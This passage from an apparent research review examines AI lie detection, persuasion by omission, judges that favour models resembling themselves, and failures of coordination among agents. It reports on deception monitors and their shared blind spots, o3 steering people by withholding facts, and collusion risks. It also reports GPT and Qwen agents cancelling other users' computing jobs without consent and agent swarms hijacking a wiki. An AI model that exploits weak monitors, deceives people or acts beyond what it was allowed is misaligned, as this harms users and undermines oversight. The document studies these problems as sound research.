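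The four models included Llama 3, which is old, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was both the most accurate and the most trusting. Newer models may do better, but size alone doesn't seem to be enough. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that larger models were not notably more accurate than smaller ones. With simple prompts, models also mostly did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples of truths and lies. A meta-analysis cited in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) puts the average accuracy of trained classifiers at 74.4%. There would be no labelled examples for an agent that nobody has studied.

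The models in these tests also had no outside evidence or confession, which are the best ways to catch a lie according to truth-default theory. Outside evidence is especially valuable with an unfamiliar speaker. For example, a warehouse record shows whether the pumps exist regardless of how the supplier's AI works.

### Judging other models' lies

Models appear to be much better at judging other models. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), an AI monitor for deception flagged 88.9% of the model responses that people had labelled deceptive and 11.4% of those they had labelled honest.

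This test is easier than judging people's lies, where researchers know who actually lied. Researchers don't have that information for the models' responses, so the scores measure whether the monitor and people agree about what looks deceptive. If a lie fooled both, the test counted the monitor's judgment as correct. The comparison also left out responses that people had labelled unclear.

The table applies the published rates to the example of 1,000 statements with 20 lies. The four models' rates are calculated from their overall accuracy and truth bias, assuming that exactly half of the statements they judged were lies.

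| Detector | Lies caught | Honest statements flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example, familiar speaker | 80% | 5% | 16 of 65 |
| Example, unfamiliar speaker | 40% | 5% | 8 of 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, one experiment on people | 86% | 81% | 17 of 806 |
| Four models, statements by people | 46% | 37% | 9 of 373 |
| AI monitor, responses by models | 89% | 11% | 18 of 130 |

An alarm from Gemini 1.5 Flash or the four models would be right just over 2% of the time, about as often as picking a statement at random. The monitor's alarms would be right 14% of the time, compared with 94% in the original test. The published figures imply that about two thirds of the responses in that test were deceptive, which explains the difference.

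### Do detectors transfer?

A method that works on one kind of speech can fail on another. In the 2026 experiment by Markowitz and Levine, accuracy on one set of cheating interviews ranged from about 30% to 73% depending on the theory used. The choice of theory mattered much less for court testimony and opinions about friends.

Detectors that read a model's internal activity have a similar problem. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes to recognise four types of truth. Each probe worked on the other types, but none worked on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. So a detector can fail on a new kind of lie even when the lie comes from the same network it was trained on.

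How much a better judge helps can also depend on which model wrote the argument. In *Caught in the Act* (2025), GPT-4o was usually 10 to 20 points more accurate than the smaller GPT-4o-mini at recognising deceptive arguments written by models, but its lead was notably smaller when reasoning models wrote them.

None of these experiments trained a detector on people's lies and tested it on a chatbot's, or the reverse. Anyone who did so should report false alarms separately from misses, because a detector trained on people might catch a chatbot's lies reasonably well but also flag its honest answers for being too fluent or repetitive.

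### Producing false beliefs

Misleading another agent also requires some idea of what it knows and wants. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* with a game called MindGames. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals, for example on AI policy. Each proposal may affect safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader sees all nine effects, but the target doesn't know four of them. The target will choose the persuader's favourite if it learns two particular facts, but a different proposal if it learns everything.

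The persuader can't say anything false, so it has to win by leaving things out. A listener who checked every statement would find nothing false. Information manipulation theory, another of the seven theories that Markowitz and Levine used, predicts that omission is the most common way to deceive.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o3 with human persuaders. In one experiment, the target was a simple program that always chose the best proposal given its assigned values and what it had heard. It answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and rhetoric had no effect on it. In another experiment, people played the target. A persuader who revealed facts at random would succeed at most about 7.5% of the time.

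| Target | Were its values and knowledge shown? | o3 succeeded | Human persuaders succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Yes | 65% | 22% |
| Program | No | 6% | 29% |
| Person playing the role | No | 51% | 34% |

o3 could work out which facts to reveal when it saw what the program knew and wanted, but it was bad at finding this out. When the program's values and knowledge were hidden, o3 asked 4.7 questions on average and revealed 5.3 facts. People asked 6.1 questions and revealed only 2.5 facts. The program's short, unhelpful replies may also have hurt o3 more than they hurt people.

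Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can persuade people without planning around their beliefs, for instance through rhetoric. The people may also have been unusually easy to persuade, because the instructions told them to listen to the other player. Many seem to have found their assigned values confusing, since Moore and colleagues dropped 182 of 413 games because the person's choice before any conversation didn't fit those values. Still, the agent least like a person was the one that o3 couldn't persuade, so an unfamiliar agent may be harder to deceive as well as to model.

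Models can also change beliefs through actions instead of conversation. In a 2026 experiment, six models had to move objects or send characters into rooms so that certain characters ended up with particular beliefs. To create a false belief, a model might move an object while a character is out of the room. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of tasks and was the only model to outperform people, although its results varied more between contexts than theirs. True beliefs were easier for both models and people to create than false ones.

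Together with the lie detection experiments, these results suggest that models are better at misleading people than at noticing when people mislead them. o3's 51% is far above the 7.5% expected from random disclosure, while the 54.6% accuracy at judging lies is close to the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models were different.

A plausible reason for the difference is that a persuader can choose its method and adjust it as the target replies, while a listener must deal with whatever method the speaker chose. Pfründer and colleagues found that a language model was good at making lies sound true but poor at making truths sound like lies, which suggests that it had learned more about how honest people sound than about how liars sound.

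### Judges that resemble the speaker

Similarity can make an AI system too generous when it judges another, even though it should also help the judge know what honest answers from that system look like.

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles. The models disproportionately favoured their own. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time, and training models to recognise their own work better increased their preference for it. For one of the two sets of articles, swapping the labels on the summaries made GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 prefer the ones wrongly labelled as theirs.

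Some self-preference is reasonable, because a strong model's answer is often the better one. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that this explains much of the preference in capable models. Stronger models were wrong less often, but when they were wrong, they showed more harmful bias towards their own answers than weaker models did. Long reasoning before the verdict reduced this bias. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 models, in which greater capability didn't reduce self-preference.

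The bias extends to models that merely resemble the judge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are by how often they agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. A simple version of the measure is

k = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, k is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The judge would then be wrong on 55% of the questions that the other model gets wrong, compared with 10% if their mistakes were independent. (The version that Goel and colleagues used also considers which wrong answers the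 models favour and how confident they are.)

Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' answers to exam questions without an answer key. The correlation between a judge's score for a model and the model's similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Accuracy could explain part of this, since accurate models also tend to resemble each other. When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were still significant for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and Llama got 51%.

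These judges were marking mistakes, and a speaker that believes its own mistake isn't lying. The same weakness should still affect lie detection, because a judge that shares the speaker's gaps in knowledge won't notice when the speaker exploits one. If the purchasing agent and the supplier's AI came from the same developer, the agent might raise fewer false alarms about the other's odd habits but accept more of its false claims. A judge from another developer might help less than hoped, since Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

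## What would shared blind spots do to cooperation and safety among many agents?

An error in an agent model does harm only when it changes what somebody does. A simple game called the stag hunt shows how much harm it can do. Two hunters each decide, without consulting the other, whether to hunt a stag or a hare. If both hunt the stag, each gets a payoff of 4. Anyone who hunts a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and anyone who hunts the stag alone gets 0. The hospital's joint order is a similar choice, since ordering in bulk at a discount is better than buying alone only if the neighbouring buyer joins.

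If the partner joins with probability p, hunting the stag yields 4p on average and hunting a hare yields 3, so the stag is the better choice only when p is above 0.75. If p is 0.9 but the agent estimates 0.6, it hunts a hare and gets 0.6 less than the stag would have yielded on average. If p is 0.5 but the agent estimates 0.9, it hunts the stag and averages 2, which is 1 less than the hare yields. Estimating 0.8 when p is 0.95 makes no difference, because the agent hunts the stag either way.

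Too little trust is harder to correct than too much. An agent that trusts too readily hunts the stag alone, catches nothing, and can learn from the failure. But if two agents underestimate each other's willingness to cooperate, both hunt hares, and each sees its prediction confirmed. Assuming that the partner is rational doesn't help, because a rational agent hunts whatever it expects its partner to hunt.

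### Partners trained with copies of themselves

AI agents can work well with copies of themselves and badly with strangers. Researchers first found this in small systems that learn by trial and error. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it as often as they can. Some agents learned by playing with copies of themselves (self-play), and others by playing with a program that imitated recorded human players.

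The self-play agents did very well when paired with each other. They did much worse when paired with a model that imitated human play and that they had not trained with, and they struggled to match an agent that copied people. Self-play had already produced agents that beat experts at games such as Go, but those games are competitive, so an opponent who plays worse than expected only helps. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that expects a perfect opponent plans for a payoff of 3 and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative version, the agent plans for 8 but gets 1 because its partner makes a mistake.

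Carroll and colleagues' explanation is that self-play agents expect their partner to be like themselves, which amounts to projection. In one kitchen, the agents used only the top pot and waited beside it while their human partner filled the bottom one. In another, they kept going round in one direction and colliding with people until the person gave way. When 60 people played, the agents trained with the human imitator did better than the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and about as well in the other two. The gap was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the agents' habits.

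An imperfect model of people was enough to help these learning agents, but it didn't help a planning program. The planner did better with an exact model of its partner, and it got stuck in loops when the model was slightly wrong.

Even agents built the same way can fail to coordinate. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Strangers have no way to agree on one of the nine, so they would match only one time in nine if they tried. They should both pull the tenth, because it is the only one that stands out. Self-play never leads to that choice, because two agents that train together can settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time.

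Hu and colleagues found the same problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on a limited number of hints. One kind of self-play agent averaged 23.97 with its training partner and 2.52 with agents trained separately by the same method. Each pair had developed its own code. One agent would hint at a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and an agent from another pair would take it to mean "play your second card".

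Other-play shuffles the colours differently for each player during training, so a code that depends on a particular colour stops working. This raised the score with unfamiliar partners from 2.52 to 15.32. Training the agents to judge whether each card was playable raised it to 17.65 on its own, and the two changes together raised it to 22.07. Twenty members of a board game club averaged 15.75 with the best of the resulting agents and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent.

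### Pairing different language models

Language models might avoid this problem because they learn many of the same conventions from human text. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points at Hanabi and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams of one Grok 3 Mini and one to four o4-minis scored in between, so mixing the models didn't cause the collapse that Hu and colleagues saw.

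Newer models do much better with strangers. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave each of several language models up to two hours to write a program that plays a cooperative game. Each model could test its program only by pairing it with a copy of itself, but was told to write one that would do well with partners others had written independently. The table shows scores averaged over the six kitchens of a harder version of Overcooked, where bad play can make the score negative. A "stranger" is a partner that the same method or model produced in a separate run.

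| Source of the player | Score with its own partner | Score with a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play training | 171 | −17 |
| Other-play training | 142 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 181 | 159 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 178 | 156 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 |

Programs written by models from different companies also worked together. Every such pairing beat the best earlier results for unfamiliar partners, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 made the best pair. Weaker models did worse. The result doesn't seem to depend on remembering the game, since GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six kitchens, and the programs also worked in two new kitchens.

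The models' instructions also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked the models to get the highest score with a copy, the stronger models wrote more specialised programs, whose scores fell further when they were paired with unfamiliar partners. So greater ability didn't make the models' programs compatible by default.

These strangers may still be quite alike, because all of the models learned from similar text. A harder test uses the cooperative card game Hanabi, with a bot partner that follows conventions popular among human players. Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.9 with this bot. Agents from one of the best specialised training methods scored only 5.2 with it, although they scored 24.1 with their own partners. After Fable read a guide to the conventions, its programs scored 20.3, close to the 21.1 that the bot scores with itself. Two systems that can agree on written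 conventions beforehand may therefore need to know much less about how the other works.

Carroll and colleagues suggested that agents might learn more general habits if they trained in many kitchens. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied both the kitchens and the partners, and its agents coordinated with people better than agents trained with earlier methods did. The study included 73 human players.

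Being alike doesn't guarantee good teamwork either. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) compared how well eleven models did alone and in pairs. When two copies of a model worked together, 80% to 86% of the loss in performance came from coordinating with each other, and the rest came from having to piece together scattered information. A formula that predicted the loss in same-model pairs from the shape of the conversation also worked for mixed pairs, which suggests that both kinds of pair fail in similar ways.

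### Predicting a partner and adapting to it

Some of these failures can occur even when a model predicts its partner well, because it can still respond badly. Riemer and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind, which is the ability to predict a partner, from functional theory of mind, which is the ability to adapt to that partner. They argue that most tests borrowed from psychology measure only the literal kind, because testers assume that people who can predict a partner will use that knowledge.

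The simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that makes the same move every time. A win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, the best reply is always paper, and a player that chooses at random scores an average of 1 point a round less than one that always plays paper.

| Player | Correct predictions | Points given up per round | Points it would have given up by acting on its predictions |
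|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| A 32B version of DeepSeek-R1 | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| A simple counting program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama 2 played almost at random despite having information about its opponent's next move. Choosing each move equally often is the game's Nash equilibrium, so it is the safest way to play against an ideal opponent, but it gains nothing from a predictable one. Llama 3 70B gave up 0.24 points a round even when the prompt included the opponent's next move, so a lack of information can't have been the problem.

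The tested version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, showed the opposite pattern, playing very well but predicting poorly when asked. But it did badly at the prisoner's dilemma against a partner that copies the player's last move, even though it predicted 88.9% of that partner's moves. It gave up 4.8 points a round, compared with 0.25 for the counting program. Predicting such a partner's moves isn't enough to do well, because a player must also consider how its own move will affect the partner's next one.

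These models are old, and Chirra and colleagues' results suggest that current ones adapt far better. But the distinction still appears in newer work. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), two agents' accuracies in predicting their partner's next task differed by at most 0.01, but one agent duplicated the partner's work less often.

### "It is like me, so it will do what I do"

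An agent that meets a copy of itself might be able to cooperate without knowing anything else about it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made an argument of this kind in 1983 about the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet two defectors end up worse off than two cooperators. Hofstadter reasoned that two equally rational players facing the same problem will reach the same answer. They will then either both cooperate and get 3 each or both defect and get 1 each, so a rational player who understands this will cooperate. He called this superrationality.

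The argument also works for imperfect copies. If the partner makes the same choice with probability s, cooperating yields 3s on average and defecting yields s + 5(1 − s), or 5 − 4s. Cooperating is better when s is above 5/7, or about 71%.

The standard objection is that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, so similarity helps to predict the partner but gives no reason to cooperate. If the partner will cooperate with probability q, cooperating has an expected payoff of 3q and defecting has one of 1 + 4q, which is higher for every q. Defenders of cooperation reply that when exact copies receive the same input, one can't cooperate while the other defects, so the objection relies on outcomes that can't happen. Philosophers still disagree. When Hofstadter put the dilemma to 20 friends, 14 defected.

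Even if Hofstadter was right, the similarity has to be real and has to extend to the decision at hand. Suppose half of the agents that look like copies of the purchasing agent are impostors that always defect. By Hofstadter's reasoning, the purchasing agent should still cooperate, because cooperating scores 3 with a real copy and 0 with an impostor, an average of 1.5, while defecting scores 1 with both. But each impostor it meets scores 5, more than a real copy does, which creates a strong incentive to build more impostors. An agent that could tell them apart would average 2 by cooperating with copies and defecting against impostors.

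One agent may easily look similar to another. Choi and colleagues found that models sometimes mistake ordinary-looking text from another company's model for text from their own family. A supplier could also run the same model as the hospital and tell it to accept every concession and offer none in return. The hospital's purchasing agent would then be wrong to infer from their identical networks that both agents will make the same choice.

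*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested pairs of copies of the same model in several kinds of game. The copies did well when both players gained by choosing the same action, as in the stag hunt, but badly when they needed to choose different actions. For example, if two copies must divide two jobs between them and each picks the job that seems more natural, both pick the same one. If each tossed a coin instead, they would pick different jobs half the time. Telling the models they were identical didn't help in these games, because it gave neither a reason to be the one that chose differently. In coordination games, the copies' advantage also disappeared when teams played instead of pairs.

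### When everyone makes the same mistake

The similarity that helps two copies coordinate in a stag hunt is a weakness when one agent is supposed to catch another's mistakes. Suppose five AI judges check a set of problems and each misses 10% of them. If their errors are independent, all five will miss the same problem 0.001% of the time (0.1⁵). If they all make the same errors, that rises to 10%, and the other four judges catch nothing that the first one missed.

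Real judges will usually be somewhere in between. Suppose all five share a blind spot that covers 5% of the problems, and their other misses are independent. All five will then miss the same 5% or so of problems, and adding a hundred more judges of the same kind wouldn't reduce this. Goel and colleagues found that capable models make increasingly similar mistakes, which suggests that the shared blind spot may be growing.

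Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how similar three language models' forecasting errors were. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of "yes" on 568 Metaculus questions with known answers. Spiro calculated each error by subtracting the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from the forecast. The errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between models, which changed little when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Based on earlier research, Spiro puts the typical correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3.

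If the errors of three equally accurate forecasters have a correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%. With a correlation of 0.2, the reduction is 53%.

However, the 0.77 correlation overstates how much the models share avoidable mistakes. Two forecasters who both correctly give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads will have errors of −0.5 whenever it lands heads and +0.5 whenever it lands tails. Their errors correlate perfectly even though neither made an avoidable mistake. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average, which is a clearer sign of a blind spot. Averaging their forecasts would still leave an average overestimate of 11 points.

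Spiro also tested whether human forecasters had absorbed the models' biases. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, the human forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but they also moved towards the truth, and Spiro found no clear influence from the models beyond that. The test would probably have missed a small effect. Before ChatGPT's release, people's biases across five topics already resembled the models', so the models may have learned some of their biases from people.

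Correlated errors can do damage even if they don't raise the average number of mistakes. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use AI purchasing agents, and on any day each agent has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that pumps are about to run out and placing a rush order for more. If the errors are independent, the supplier gets about 100 rush orders a day and rarely more than 130. If all the agents misread the same signal in the same way, it gets no rush orders on about nine days out of ten and 1,000 on the other. A supplier with stock for 200 rush orders could easily handle the independent errors but would run out on the day all 1,000 orders arrived.

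A shared blind spot can also prevent cooperation that would have worked. If all 1,000 agents underestimated how often human buyers agree to joint orders, they would stop proposing such orders, and nobody would collect the data that could show the mistake.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list correlated failures among similar systems as one of many risks from interacting AI agents. They group failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals miss a result that would suit them better. In collusion, agents cooperate although people want them to compete. They expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems improve, but conflict and collusion could get worse. More accurate models of other agents could contribute to collusion,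 since two suppliers' AIs that predict each other well might keep prices high without discussing them.

In one experiment, two copies of GPT-3.5 drove cars that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. The ordinary models failed in 2 of 40 simulations. After the researchers trained one copy on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and the other on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left, the pair failed in 31 of 40, even though each car's behaviour was correct by its own rules. Making AI systems more varied would reduce shared mistakes but could cause more failures of this kind. It therefore seems best to vary how systems judge problems while keeping their rules for dealing with each other the same.

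### Teams that fail for other reasons

Groups of AI agents can also do badly when all the members are copies of each other, so none of them needs to understand an unfamiliar agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict because 28 of the 100 test patients have sepsis and the budget covers treatment for only 14.

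A single agent did the work in one version, and in the other a manager divided it among eight coders, all running the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and between 1 and 5 points for two other models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so the gap on one task did not predict the gap on the other.

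Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the link was much weaker on the news task. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements.

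The agents' instructions are a simpler explanation than misprediction, since each coder was responsible for only one part of the program. But a coder may also have skipped the test because it wrongly expected a colleague to run it. The study didn't record what the agents expected of each other, so it can't rule this out.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people but share a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared a team, in which each user had their own agent and the agents could message each other, with a single coordinator that served everyone. The table gives results as a percentage of the best possible outcome, except for the clinic. The clinic figures are the percentage of urgent patients booked in time without leaving a displaced patient unbooked.

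| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

Many of these failures had little to do with understanding other agents. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. When patients' details arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of the cases where Opus 5's team failed to book an urgent patient in time. Three instructions to the agents raised Opus 5's result in the clinic from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's: to offer urgent patients only a same-day visit, to act on what they heard from other callers, and to book before ending the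 call.

In a fourth setting, agents placed group orders for food or booked trips, and one user had a special request. The agent placing the order was almost always sent a message about the request, but received it in time in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5's agents honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% without the rule. Making an agent read its messages addresses this failure more directly than improving its model of the other users' agents would.

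The GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or cut back other users' computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while the Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher overall, so the agents may have correctly judged what was best for the group while ignoring what the other users had agreed to.

### Observed and inferred harms

All the failures described so far happened in games, simulations or forecasts that nobody acted on. Groups of AI agents have also caused real damage. Paliskara and colleagues cite two incidents reported in 2026, one involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and one in which a swarm of agents hijacked a public wiki. They describe the problem as misaligned behaviour by agents that shared a goal, and don't suggest the agents had misjudged each other.

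The harm from shared blind spots about unfamiliar agents is inferred from several separate findings. Models share some errors in forecasting and in grading answers, and many make the same kinds of mistake about depressed patients and schoolchildren. If thousands of agents built on a few models rely on those models' predictions about others, they would probably fail with the same people and institutions at the same time. But experiments with teams show that unclear responsibilities and unread messages can cause failures that look much the same from outside.

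Companies that run many purchasing agents could use their own records to check whether deals fail because of unread messages or a shared blind spot. Unread messages should cause failures with all kinds of partners, while a shared blind spot should cause them mostly with particular kinds, such as suppliers with fixed discount limits. Failures caused by a blind spot should also continue after the agents have read every message and know who is responsible for what.
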